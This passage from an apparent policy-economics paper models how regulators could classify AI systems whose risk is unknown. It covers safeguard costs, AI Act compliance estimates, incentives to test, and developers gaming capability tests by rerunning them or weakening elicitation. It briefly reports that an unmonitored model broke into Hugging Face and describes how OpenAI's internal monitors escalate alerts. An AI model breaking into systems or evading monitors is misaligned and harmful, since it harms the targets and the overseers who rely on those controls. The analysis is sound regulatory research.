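Above p\*, the high-risk class costs less on average, and below it the low class does.

Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent half the harm, so C = 1 and r = 0.5. For a biology model that could help someone start an epidemic, L might be 1,000, which gives p\* = 1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.002. For a scheduling tool that sometimes loses people's appointments, L might be 5, which gives p\* = 1 / (0.5 × 5) = 0.4. A developer would have to be 99.8% sure that the biology model is harmless before leaving it without safeguards, but only 60% sure for the scheduling tool. Company frameworks don't state this confidence level, though a developer can calculate it from estimates of C, r and L.

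These numbers make it hard to defend one default for all unknown systems. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 untested biology models and 1% of 1,000 untested scheduling tools are dangerous. Guarding either group imposes a burden of 1,000 units. It prevents 10 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5,000 units of harm from the biology models but only 25 from the scheduling tools. Treating all unknown systems as high-risk therefore causes a net loss of 975 units on the scheduling tools, while treating them all as low-risk gives up a net benefit of 4,000 units on the biology models.

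Even for an unassessed system, people often have a rough idea of L, because they can tell how bad a harm could be before they know how likely it is. A CV-ranking tool may wrongly reject thousands of applicants, but it won't help anyone make a pathogen. A regulator could therefore set the default by the worst credible harm instead of using a single default for every system. This is harder for general-purpose models, because their worst credible harm may be unknown. That is a reason to keep safeguards on the most capable ones until their possible harms are better understood.

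p\* also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they would prevent only 10% of the harm, p\* for the scheduling tool rises to 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so these safeguards would not be worth buying even if the tool were certainly dangerous.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula assumes that someone chooses a class once and cannot change it. In practice they may learn more later, which matters a great deal if one of the choices is permanent. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows that when land development is irreversible and better information is coming, the case for postponing development is stronger than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would suggest. Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting "quasi-option value".

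Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publication would bring 10 units of benefit, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and would do 60 units of harm, and nobody could recall the copies. Publishing now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 on average, which is better than never publishing. But suppose a few months of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would lose 1 unit of benefit. Testing first and publishing only if the model is safe is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average.

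The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this reasoning to regulation. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes the expense as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. The safeguards in a precautionary default are much like this premium, and the developer can remove them if the model turns out to be harmless.

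The same reasoning can support deferral, because compliance spending can be irreversible too. An OECD chapter gives the example of equipment that has only one use, and the same is true of controls that a company builds for a badly drawn category. Anyone who appeals to option value therefore has to show which loss is harder to undo. It is clearly the harm in the case of published weights, but it may well be the compliance money for office software under half-finished standards.

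Waiting also helps only if someone learns something from it. If the tests in the example reveal nothing, the company publishes anyway and ends up with 3 instead of 4. Something similar has happened in biology, where Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models were. The results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

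Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's argument is also limited by its assumption that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. When the evidence comes only from using a system, as with a bank's figures on loan defaults, a small trial makes more sense than waiting.

### Comparing the mean or the upper bound with the threshold

Experts rarely agree on p, so a scheme also needs a rule for turning several estimates into one. Suppose five experts put the chance that a system is dangerous at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. The mean is about 1.1%, and the highest estimate, which can serve as a rough upper bound, is 5%. With C = 1 and r = 0.5, the class depends on the harm and the rule:

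| Harm if dangerous (L) | Break-even probability | Class using the mean | Class using the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | High | High |
| 100 | 2% | Low | High |
| 5 | 40% | Low | Low |

The mathematical argument for using the mean is stronger. Average harm depends only on the average probability, so using 5% instead of 1.1% has the same effect as making the harm more than four times as large. Someone who thinks the harm is that bad could raise L instead, where others can see and dispute the change.

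But a single expert can change the mean a lot. If the developer leaves out the most worried one, the mean falls to about 0.17%, and even the system with a potential harm of 1,000 drops into the low class. The upper bound also falls, to 0.5%, but using it still keeps that system in the high class.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend building safety margins into thresholds and erring on the side of safety. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology is an example of such a range. Its models pass most quick tests, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Classifying these models by an upper bound would put them in the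 high class, whereas classifying them by a mean would depend heavily on somebody's guess. A scheme that uses an upper bound and also adds a margin for the same uncertainty counts that uncertainty twice, so its designers should explain what each one covers.

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes an "α-precautionary principle" as a middle way for risks that nobody can quantify. In the economic models behind it, α is the weight on the worst plausible outcome, and the remaining weight goes on the best. The principle suggests a highly precautionary approach to climate change and a less precautionary one to nanotechnology. If we apply these weights to the experts' lowest and highest estimates, with a threshold of 2%, the system belongs in the high class when α is above about 0.4. Choosing α is still a judgement, but outsiders can see which value was chosen.

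For AI, the upper bound of the risk estimate seems the better choice for catastrophic harms and the mean for ordinary ones. If the estimates are unbiased, mistakes about thousands of scheduling tools roughly cancel out, but a mistake about one epidemic has nothing to offset it.

### Risks that precaution creates

In a 2002 essay, Sunstein objected that every option carries risks, so anyone who tried to guard against all of them would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all."

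Cybersecurity shows why this objection is serious. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker break in or help a hospital repair its systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Holding back a model could therefore leave some flaws unrepaired for longer. The resulting harm belongs in C. If it raises C from 1 to 100 for a system with L = 1,000, p\* rises from 0.002 to 0.2, and the case for caution is much weaker.

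One reply is that the risks on the two sides are often very unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends precautionary regulation, gives the example of replacing some offshore oil wells with energy-saving measures. Drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible harm, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. Sunstein's own later work offers a narrower rule that calls for extra precautions only when a harm could be irreversible or catastrophic.

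A rule limited to severe and irreversible harms avoids paralysis because it doesn't apply to most systems. It would cover the biology model but not the scheduling tool. It helps less with cybersecurity, where either releasing or withholding a model could lead to irreversible harm, such as the theft of medical records. OpenAI's plan to give defenders early access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities is a better response there, because it reduces the harm from withholding the model while keeping the safeguards for everyone else.

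### What safeguards have cost developers

In August 2026, while Astra's class was still unsettled, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models need to run, though it said the figure varies substantially between workloads. The system inspects a model's internal activity at every token the model produces and passes suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

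eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to monitoring. That is too high. If the monitored work takes 100 units, the monitors take another 20, which is a sixth of the total, and much of OpenAI's computing falls outside the requirement.

Treating an unclassified model as high-risk explains only part of the 20% compute overhead. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Doubts about Astra's class only extended the requirement to all of Astra's other tool use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson described the overhead as a cost of internal research.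 eWeek reported that OpenAI would not pass this cost directly to customers, but expected them to wait longer for new models.

Delays and friction are harder to measure in dollars. OpenAI said that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Astra's release was also delayed, and legitimate security researchers put up with identity checks and rerouted requests.

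The opposite mistake, underestimating a system, was also expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI saved the cost of monitoring, but the break-in was one of the reasons it paused training for two weeks. This is only one incident, and the pause does not reflect what the break-in cost Hugging Face.

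Anthropic introduced the safeguards for ASL-3, its own high-risk class, "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", though it gave no figure. It warned that the costs might not stay reasonable at higher levels, and cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". If no safeguard is available, the developer has to compare the harm with what would be lost by not building the model.

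Even very expensive safeguards can be worthwhile against the worst dangers. If L is $200 billion, which is severe harm by OpenAI's definition, and safeguards costing $1 billion prevent half of it, the break-even probability is 1%.

### What the AI Act's high-risk duties would cost

The most detailed estimate comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission paid for. The researchers listed the tasks each requirement would involve and estimated how long each would take. For an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop, the total came to €29,277 a year, about 17% of the development cost. Human oversight and technical robustness made up nearly two-thirds of this. The estimate excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and the researchers called it tentative because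 the law was not final.

The European Commission's own figures were lower. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that compliance would cost up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and verification another 2–5%. Developers of systems outside the high-risk class would pay nothing extra.

Industry groups and critics of the Act produced much higher figures. One is Mueller's estimate for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article arguing the industry's side, also cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association.

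| Who made the estimate | Cost to a company |
|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, for the Commission | €29,277 a year per product, and €16,800–23,000 for certification; a new quality management system costs €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| European Commission | €6,000–7,000 once per application, €5,000–8,000 in recurring costs, and €3,000–7,500 for verification |
| Mueller, for the Center for Data Innovation | Up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system |
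| German AI Association | €300,000 a year to operate, more than €200,000 for certification, and €100,000 for staff |

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) rejected the €31 billion figure. The think tank, which had led the Commission's study, thought Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk. The 17% also applied only to companies that were not already following any of the required practices.

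Much of the remaining gap comes from the quality management system, a company-wide set of procedures for checking products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller counted the cost of setting one up, while Commission staff considered this misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. Both can be right, because a medical device maker probably has such a system, but a start-up selling its first hiring tool may have to build one. The start-up can then spread the cost over later products, so its first high-risk product is by far the most expensive.

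None of these figures covers every effect. The UK government noted in its evidence report that the Commission's study counted only compliance costs, not effects such as a disproportionate burden on small companies. The Center for Data Innovation (2021) left deterred investment out of its total because it could not quantify the amount.

When the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated how much the lack of technical standards would add to costs. It used a maximum cost of €100–500 million a year for all providers, plus about €100 million for verification, and expected both to rise by 34% without standards, which would add €68–204 million a year. The 34% came from a survey in which 40% of respondents gave no figure, and it matches the survey average only if all of them are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them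 out gives an average of about 57%, so the staff may have understated the savings from waiting.

Which default makes sense can depend on the estimate of compliance costs. Suppose a biased hiring tool would do €1 million of harm a year and the high-risk duties would prevent half of it. If the duties cost €29,277 a year, they are worth it when the chance of serious bias is above about 6%. If they cost the German association's figure of €300,000 a year for that one tool, the chance would have to be above 60%.

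## Which rules reward leaving risk unmeasured

The break-even calculation takes the probability of danger as given, but the developer of a new system largely decides whether anyone learns that probability. Testing costs money and may show that the system is dangerous, so a developer may prefer not to test if the rules impose only light duties for untested systems.

### One developer under every rule

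Suppose a company has built a system that it believes is dangerous with probability p. Over the product's life, classifying it as high-risk would cost the company 100 in safeguards, delay and lost sales, and classifying it as low-risk would cost nothing. A perfect test costs 20, and the company tests only if testing lowers its expected cost. Real companies also test out of conscience or to protect their reputation, but leaving those motives out isolates the effect of the classification rule.

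Take a company with p = 0.3.

- **Precautionary default.** Without a test, the company pays 100. With one, it expects to pay 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50, so it tests.
- **Provisional tier with a burden of 40, where the company may hide bad results.** After a bad result it says nothing and stays in the tier. Testing costs 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 32 on average, which is less than 40, so it tests.
- **The same tier, where the company must report bad results.** A bad result now puts the system in the high class. Testing costs 50 on average, so the company stays ignorant and pays 40.
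- **Deferral with no burden.** The company pays nothing if it does not test and at least 20 if it does, so it never tests.

For any other company, let U be the cost of leaving the system untested. If the company can hide a bad result, testing is cheaper when 20 + p × U is less than U, or p < 1 − 20/U. If it must report a bad result, testing is cheaper when 20 + 100p is less than U, or p < (U − 20)/100. When U is 20 or less, no company tests in either case.

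A system in a provisional tier can also move to the high class when the tier expires. If that happens halfway through the product's life, the average burden of not testing rises from 40 to 70. The table applies each rule to 1,000 companies whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 500 of their systems are dangerous.

| Rule for untested systems | Company tests if p is below | Systems tested | Harmless systems cleared | Dangerous systems in the high class |
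|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary default | 0.8 | 800 | 480 | 500 |
| Provisional tier, bad results hidden | 0.5 | 500 | 375 | 0 |
| Provisional tier, bad results reported | 0.2 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Tier that becomes the high class halfway, hidden | 0.71 | 714 | 459 | 500, from halfway |
| Tier that becomes the high class halfway, reported | 0.5 | 500 | 375 | 125 at once, 375 from halfway |
| Deferral | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

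Under every rule except deferral, the companies that test are those that expect favorable results. In the provisional tier with reporting, 800 systems stay untested, and 480 of them are dangerous. Under the precautionary default, 200 systems stay untested, and 180 of them are dangerous, but the untested systems have the full safeguards.

Under a precautionary default, hiding a bad result makes no difference, because the system stays in the high-risk class either way. The regulator therefore doesn't have to find out what the company knows, as it would in a provisional tier with reporting.

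A company whose model is above the AI Act's compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption, so it has much the same reason to test as it would under a precautionary default. A company below the threshold has no reason under the rule to look for systemic risk, since a bad result could only lead the Commission to designate its model.

The rebuttal also needs a fair chance of success. If the Commission accepted only half of the good results, a test costing 20 would remove a burden of 100 with probability (1 − p)/2, and companies would test only when p is below 0.6. If it accepted 20% or fewer, no company would test. Vague standards of proof, such as the Act's requirement that arguments be "sufficiently substantiated", can therefore discourage testing even if officials mean to be careful.

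### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a seller might reveal its product's quality even when no law requires it. Suppose four sellers know that their products carry risks of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If all four stay silent, buyers assume the average of 25. The sellers at 10 and 20 then disclose their figures, because their risks are below that average. Buyers now assume an average of 35 for the remaining two, so the seller at 30 discloses as well. Only the seller at 40 is left, and buyers can infer its risk from its silence.

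This "unravelling" requires every seller to know its own risk. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) drops that assumption and lets each firm decide whether to pay for the information. Some silent firms are then hiding bad results, and others never looked. Buyers can't tell them apart, so a firm that knows its product is dangerous benefits from being grouped with firms that never looked. Those firms can't easily prove their ignorance, because an outside auditor could not confirm that a firm lacks the information.

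AI developers are in this second situation, but a regulator can still draw conclusions from silence. In the provisional tier with hidden results, 625 of the 1,000 companies report nothing, and 500 of their systems (80%) are dangerous. A regulator who knew this could set the burden on silent companies at 80% of the burden for the high class. More companies would then test and clear their systems, and the dangerous share of the silent group would rise to 94%. If the regulator kept adjusting, the burden would settle at about 96%, short of 100% because about 22 companies with harmless systems would still not find a test worthwhile.

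No actual regulator could do this calculation, because it would have to know how companies' beliefs are distributed. A precautionary default gets nearly the same result by presuming that untested systems are high-risk. This is slightly unfair to the 20 companies whose harmless systems stay in the high class untested, but it ensures that the 500 with dangerous systems gain nothing by staying silent.

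When a contract leaves a gap, courts usually fill it with the term most parties would have wanted. In a 1989 article, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a term one party dislikes, which they called a "penalty default", can be better if it makes the informed party disclose what it knows. They discuss *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft. The miller could not recover his lost profits because he had not told the carrier what a delay would cost. A miller who wants lost profits covered therefore has to give the carrier that information when they make the contract.

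A precautionary default puts similar pressure on an AI developer, but the developer's position differs from the miller's in two ways. The miller already knows how much his mill earns and can easily tell the carrier, whereas the developer has to pay for tests to learn how risky its system is. The default therefore works only if being placed in the high-risk class costs the developer much more than testing. The miller also has little reason to exaggerate, because the carrier would charge him more, but a developer that understates its system's danger gets lighter duties, and the people who might be harmed are not party to any bargain.

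### When a duty to report discourages testing

A regulator that finds companies hiding bad results will want to make them report. In the example, requiring reports reduces the number of companies that test from 500 to 200. In the model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), a seller always tests and discloses when disclosure is voluntary, but might not when it is mandatory.

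The paradox arises because testing is free in their setting. Without a duty to disclose, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result, so not testing doesn't protect a seller. With a duty, they assume that a silent seller never tested. The example shows the same pattern if the test is free. In the provisional tier, every company tests if it can hide bad results, but only those with p below 0.4 test if they have to report.

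For AI, thorough tests are expensive. Developers also can't stay as ignorant as these sellers, because they learn something about a system's abilities while training it and using it themselves. A duty to report ordinary internal results would therefore produce some information, even if it discouraged special tests.

Polinsky and Shavell find that firms learn more when they are allowed to keep their results quiet, even if the cost of information varies between firms. A firm that gets a bad result can protect itself by staying quiet. But buyers suspect quiet firms of hiding something, which hurts firms that never investigated and gives them another reason to do so. The example includes only the protection, since the provisional burden stays at 40 however suspicious the silence looks.

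In the example, the duty puts 20 dangerous systems in the high class, but it also keeps 195 harmless systems that would otherwise have been cleared in the provisional tier. It raises the companies' total costs, including tests, from 35,000 to 38,000, or by 150 for each dangerous system it catches. If full safeguards on a dangerous system would prevent more than 150 of additional harm, the duty is worthwhile despite the lost tests.

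A precautionary default does much better on these numbers. It costs the companies 68,000 in total, 30,000 more than the provisional tier with reporting, but it puts another 480 dangerous systems in the high class, at about 63 for each additional system. The advantage depends on half the systems being dangerous. If all 1,000 companies had p = 0.01, they would all test under either rule, and both rules would cost the same.

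Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either requiring firms to disclose risks or letting them keep quiet can be better for society. The main benefit of letting firms keep quiet is that more good news reaches customers, who then buy products they would have avoided. This is a benefit for office software, but a weak reason to let a company conceal that its system can help someone make a pathogen. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, bad news also reduces sales because customers bear the harm, but someone who catches an engineered disease was probably never a customer.

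Shavell (1994), by contrast, finds in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Some information gets its holder a better price without making anything more valuable, and money spent acquiring it is wasted. The results of tests for dangerous capabilities are rarely like this, because the developer can act on them and outsiders benefit from the resulting safeguards. Too little testing therefore seems a more likely problem than too much.

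*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2020) finds that mandatory disclosure gives the best possible outcome if both sides know equally little before anyone investigates. If the owner starts with better information, as owners often do, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can be more efficient under certain conditions. An AI developer usually starts with better information, and its private estimate of p lets it avoid the tests it expects to fail.

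Heavier penalties for concealment can backfire. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studies a seller who owes damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages or the chance of being caught makes the seller disclose less often. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. A fine paid to the state would not reassure buyers in this way, and a regulator can set large fines without giving silent companies a lighter risk class.

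*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds a related effect in capital markets, where the risk of being sued for hiding bad news leads companies to disclose less good news. But it argues that a stricter legal environment may still be an efficient way to get more information to investors. For AI classification, it is safer to conclude that a reporting duty needs to be backed by either a heavy burden on untested systems or a duty to test.

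### Deadlines and late tests

Automatic escalation provides some of that burden. In the provisional tier with reporting, it raises the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5, so a company with p = 0.3 now tests. If companies can hide bad results, escalation raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.71. An expiry date that didn't lead to a heavier class would change neither cut-off.

These figures are for a company that tests either at launch or never. If it can test later, a reporting duty gives it a reason to wait until just before the deadline. It then pays 20 for the first half of the product's life in the provisional tier, 20 for the test and, if the result is bad, 50 for the second half. That averages 40 + 50p, compared with 20 + 100p for testing at launch and 70 for never testing.

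A company with p below 0.4 still tests at launch, one with p between 0.4 and 0.6 waits before testing, and one with p above 0.6 never tests. More companies test overall, which is good, but among those that test, the ones with the more worrying systems first get lighter duties for half the system's lifetime. A rule could require some of the evidence early or raise the burden in steps. If companies can hide their results, they never gain by waiting, because a bad result doesn't worsen their position.

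A shorter tier reduces this problem. If the high class began after a tenth of the product's life instead of half, never testing would cost 94 on average. With a reporting duty, companies with p below 0.4 would still test at launch. Those with p between 0.4 and about 0.78 would wait until just before the deadline, but would have lighter duties for only a tenth of the product's life. If a developer replaces an AI product within a year, even a six-month tier may cover most of its useful life, and the developer could retire it before the deadline. The deadline should therefore carry over to the next version unless the developer can show that the differences matter.

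### Liability for what the developer knew

Courts may treat a company more harshly if it knew about a danger and sold the product anyway. Suppose a known danger adds 60 to the company's expected liability. Under the precautionary default, testing then costs 20 + 160p, while not testing still costs 100, so the cut-off for p falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The extra liability is meant to punish recklessness, but it also rewards a company for not testing.

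In the provisional tier with hidden results, the same liability of 60 lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2, exactly as a reporting duty does, because it raises the loss from a concealed danger to 100. If a legislator avoids a reporting duty to encourage testing, liability imposed by the courts may discourage testing just as much.

The disincentive to test disappears if a company is equally liable for a danger that a reasonable test would have revealed. Not testing then costs 100 + 60p instead of 100, and the cut-off returns to 0.8. Courts would have to decide what counts as a reasonable test, which is difficult when the field has no settled standard, so a published minimum standard for testing would help them.

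The economics of accidents supports this approach. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared strict liability, under which injurers pay for harm however careful they were, with several negligence rules, under which they pay only if they fell short of a standard. According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, strict liability leads to the socially best amount of investigation and care, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details, including whether the standard covers the decision to become informed as well as the level of care.

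Strict liability could lead companies to test even during a deferral. Suppose a system has probability p of being dangerous, and testing it costs 20. A dangerous system without safeguards would do 200 of harm, all of which the company must pay for, and safeguards costing 100 would prevent that harm entirely. A company that sells without testing or safeguards expects to pay 200p. One that tests, and adds safeguards only after a bad result, expects to pay 20 + 100p. One that adds safeguards without testing pays 100.

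Testing is the company's cheapest option when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2 it is cheaper to sell the system with neither a test nor safeguards, and above 0.8 it is cheaper to install the safeguards without testing. Here only companies with good reason to think their systems are harmless skip both, which is close to what a regulator would want.

The result fails if the company can't pay. With only 90 in assets, it expects to lose at most 90p by selling without a test, which is always less than 20 + 100p, so it never tests. The worst AI harms could exceed the assets of nearly any developer. Victims would also have to trace the harm to a particular system, which may be impossible if the attacker hid which one they used.

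Insurance can also weaken the incentive to measure risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that companies may be better off without information about their risk even when it is free. An uninformed company can insure against the possibility that its activity is the dangerous kind, while a company that investigates first may learn that it is and then have to pay more for care and insurance. Annual renewals restore part of the incentive, since insurers can charge more after a bad record. American insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and where they do, uninformed companies have less of this protection.

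Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory, because customers expect full compensation and so don't need to know the risk. This result also doesn't transfer easily to AI, because nobody can fully compensate the victims of an epidemic, and the information is useful to hospitals and governments that never bought the system. Developers should therefore report dangerous results even where liability is strict.

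### When the safeguards already exist

The precautionary default encourages testing only if the high class costs more than the test. Suppose the company already built the safeguards for an earlier product, so the high class adds only 15 to the cost of the new one. A test that costs 20 then can't save the company money, whatever p is. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025, when it decided to place its next most advanced model under enhanced protection whether or not testing was finished.

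This case is the best in one respect, because every system gets the safeguards. But nobody learns whether the system is harmless enough to do without them or dangerous enough to need stronger ones. The lack of testing is a serious problem if there is a class above the high one. Suppose that class costs 100, and the system is placed there unless its developer shows it doesn't belong. If the developer puts the chance that it does belong there at q, testing and then complying costs 20 + 15(1 − q) + 100q on average. That is less than 100 when q is below about 0.76, so testing is again cheaper for the developer.

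A precautionary default therefore has to apply at each threshold separately. Otherwise a developer could stay in a high class it finds acceptable, just as a bank can stay with a provisional rating. Regulators can also pay for tests or require them, since the information may be worth more to others than to the developer. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of mandatory disclosure, the firm's benefit from information is exactly half of society's when demand for the product is linear.

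A subsidy would not encourage testing under every rule. If the government paid 15 of the 20 that a test costs, the cut-off would rise from 0.2 to 0.35 in the provisional tier with reporting and from 0.8 to 0.95 under the original precautionary default. Under deferral with no burden, companies would still not test, because even a free test could not move their systems into a lower class.

### Tests that are easy to pass

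The precautionary default looks strong partly because the test in the example is perfect. In practice, testers can fail to elicit a dangerous ability, and a developer whose system would otherwise stay in the high-risk class benefits when they fail.

Suppose the test misses half of the dangerous systems. A company with p = 0.9 would not buy the perfect test, which would cost it 20 + 90 = 110 on average, but it buys the weak test, which costs it 20 + 45 = 65. All 1,000 companies now test, which makes the rule look very successful, but 250 of the 500 dangerous systems end up in the low class.

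A developer can weaken a test without falsifying anything by stopping after a few days, giving the model poor tools, or testing a version that refuses dangerous requests. Each choice saves money and makes the result more favorable to the developer. A provisional tier with reporting creates a weaker temptation to do this, because a pass saves the company only 40 instead of 100. The regulator has to care more about the quality of the tests when the incentive to test is stronger.

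A developer can also get a dangerous system into the low class by repeating the test. Suppose each attempt independently has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and the developer needs only one pass. After a failure, another attempt costs 20 and has a 30% chance of saving 100, so it is worth making. The developer therefore keeps testing, and every dangerous system eventually gets into the low class, after about 3.3 attempts on average at a total cost of about 67.

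With a miss rate of 10%, another attempt would save 10 on average, which is less than its cost of 20. But automated tests can cost very little to repeat. If a rerun costs 2, it is worthwhile at any miss rate above 2%. Better tests are therefore not enough unless the regulator also counts the attempts. Bond issuers can do something similar by approaching several rating agencies and using the most favourable rating.

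Product markets give some reason to expect undemanding tests. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies a seller who doesn't know its asset's quality and can choose both the test and whether to disclose the result. It finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a social planner could improve the information and lower wasteful testing costs by raising the certification standard. Buyers in such a market can discount a certificate that was easy to earn, but a classification rule that accepts any pass treats easy and demanding tests alike.

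*Minimum elicitation standards* are the most direct remedy. They could specify the tools, time and expertise that testers must use, and require tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Suppose a standard raises the cost of a test to 30 but cuts the miss rate to 10%. Under the precautionary default, companies test when 30 + 90p is below 100, so the cut-off is p = 0.78, close to the old one. In the provisional tier with reporting, the cut-off falls from 0.2 to 0.11. Strict testing standards therefore work better when untested systems face a heavy burden.

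A standard covers only what its writers thought of. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules that required mattress makers to test fire resistance for only 30 minutes and didn't require them to test whether the smoke was toxic. A list of AI tests would go out of date much faster than a mattress standard. A better rule would require testers to show that their methods can bring out abilities that researchers already know a comparable model has, and to update those methods regularly.

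*Imperfect Product Testing and Market Size* (1994) describes markets in which an imperfect test makes it harder for good products to compete with bad ones, and in which making the test slightly more accurate raises the profits of lower-quality sellers. The analysis concerns sales, not safety classes, but it is a reason for regulators to consider who chooses to take a test and what happens after a failure, as well as how accurate the test is.

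Registering tests in advance keeps developers from repeating a test until a system passes. Before testing, the developer would file the system's version, the method, the number of attempts and the passing score, and every result would count. If the rule required a system to pass all three registered attempts, a dangerous system with a 30% chance of passing each one would get through only 2.7% of the time. The rule would also hold back more harmless systems. If each attempt had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless system, about 14% of harmless systems would fail at least one of the three.

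A developer can get around registration by rehearsing in private and registering only when it expects to pass. The regulator could partly prevent this by requiring registration before training ends and asking for the logs of all earlier runs on similar tasks. Neither measure would stop a developer from training the system on material that resembles the test, so the tasks would also have to stay secret.

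*Testing by outsiders* lets the tasks stay secret from the developer. But a tester that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that can choose among testers will prefer the most lenient one. The regulator should assign the tester and receive every result, and the developer should pay a fixed fee into a common fund. The tester would need the same access to the model as the developer's own staff. Otherwise it would elicit less of the model's capability, and the model would pass more easily than in an internal test.

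Relying on a single outside tester can also reduce the amount of testing. In *Test Design*, a monopolist certifier maximises its revenue by setting a higher standard but testing less. A public tester might not do this because it has no profit motive, but a staff shortage could also limit testing. Developers willing to be tested would then have to wait in the high-risk class, and could reasonably complain that the precautionary default no longer rewarded them for measuring risk.

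## What chemicals, bank capital and medical device rules show

The testing model predicts that companies will leave a risk unmeasured when a bad result would cost them more than no result. Regulators of chemicals, bank lending and medical devices had to choose a default class long before AI regulators did. They chose different defaults, so their records are a rough check on the prediction.

### American chemicals before and after 2016

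The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let chemicals already on the American market stay there without review. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put their number at 62,000 in 1979, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing chemicals under the law. EDF, an environmental campaign group, counted about 22,000 more that entered the market later. Companies had to notify the EPA before making these newer chemicals but did not have to test them.

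GAO explained in 2009 that the EPA could order tests only after demonstrating certain health or environmental risks. The best evidence of those risks would often have come from those tests. The default class therefore imposed very light requirements, and the EPA had to prove risk without having the data.

The EPA ordered few tests. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990), it had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals in the law's first 14 years, and had not finished assessing those. By 2006 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* reported in 2013 that the EPA could need three to five years to finalise a rule requiring tests, and companies another two to two and a half years to carry them out, so data could arrive more than seven years after the EPA decided to ask for it.

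Companies introduced about 700 new chemicals a year and generally did not test them voluntarily. As GAO described in 2005, the EPA instead predicted their toxicity with models that compared them with structurally similar chemicals. This was a proxy rule, and GAO thought it gave only limited assurance that the EPA would identify risks before a chemical went on sale.

One substantial exception was an EPA programme that asked companies to volunteer data on chemicals made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. The programme covered about 2,800 of these chemicals, so public requests can evidently produce data that a light default does not. But the industry would not supply data for more than 200 high-volume chemicals, and the EPA could do little about those without evidence of risk.

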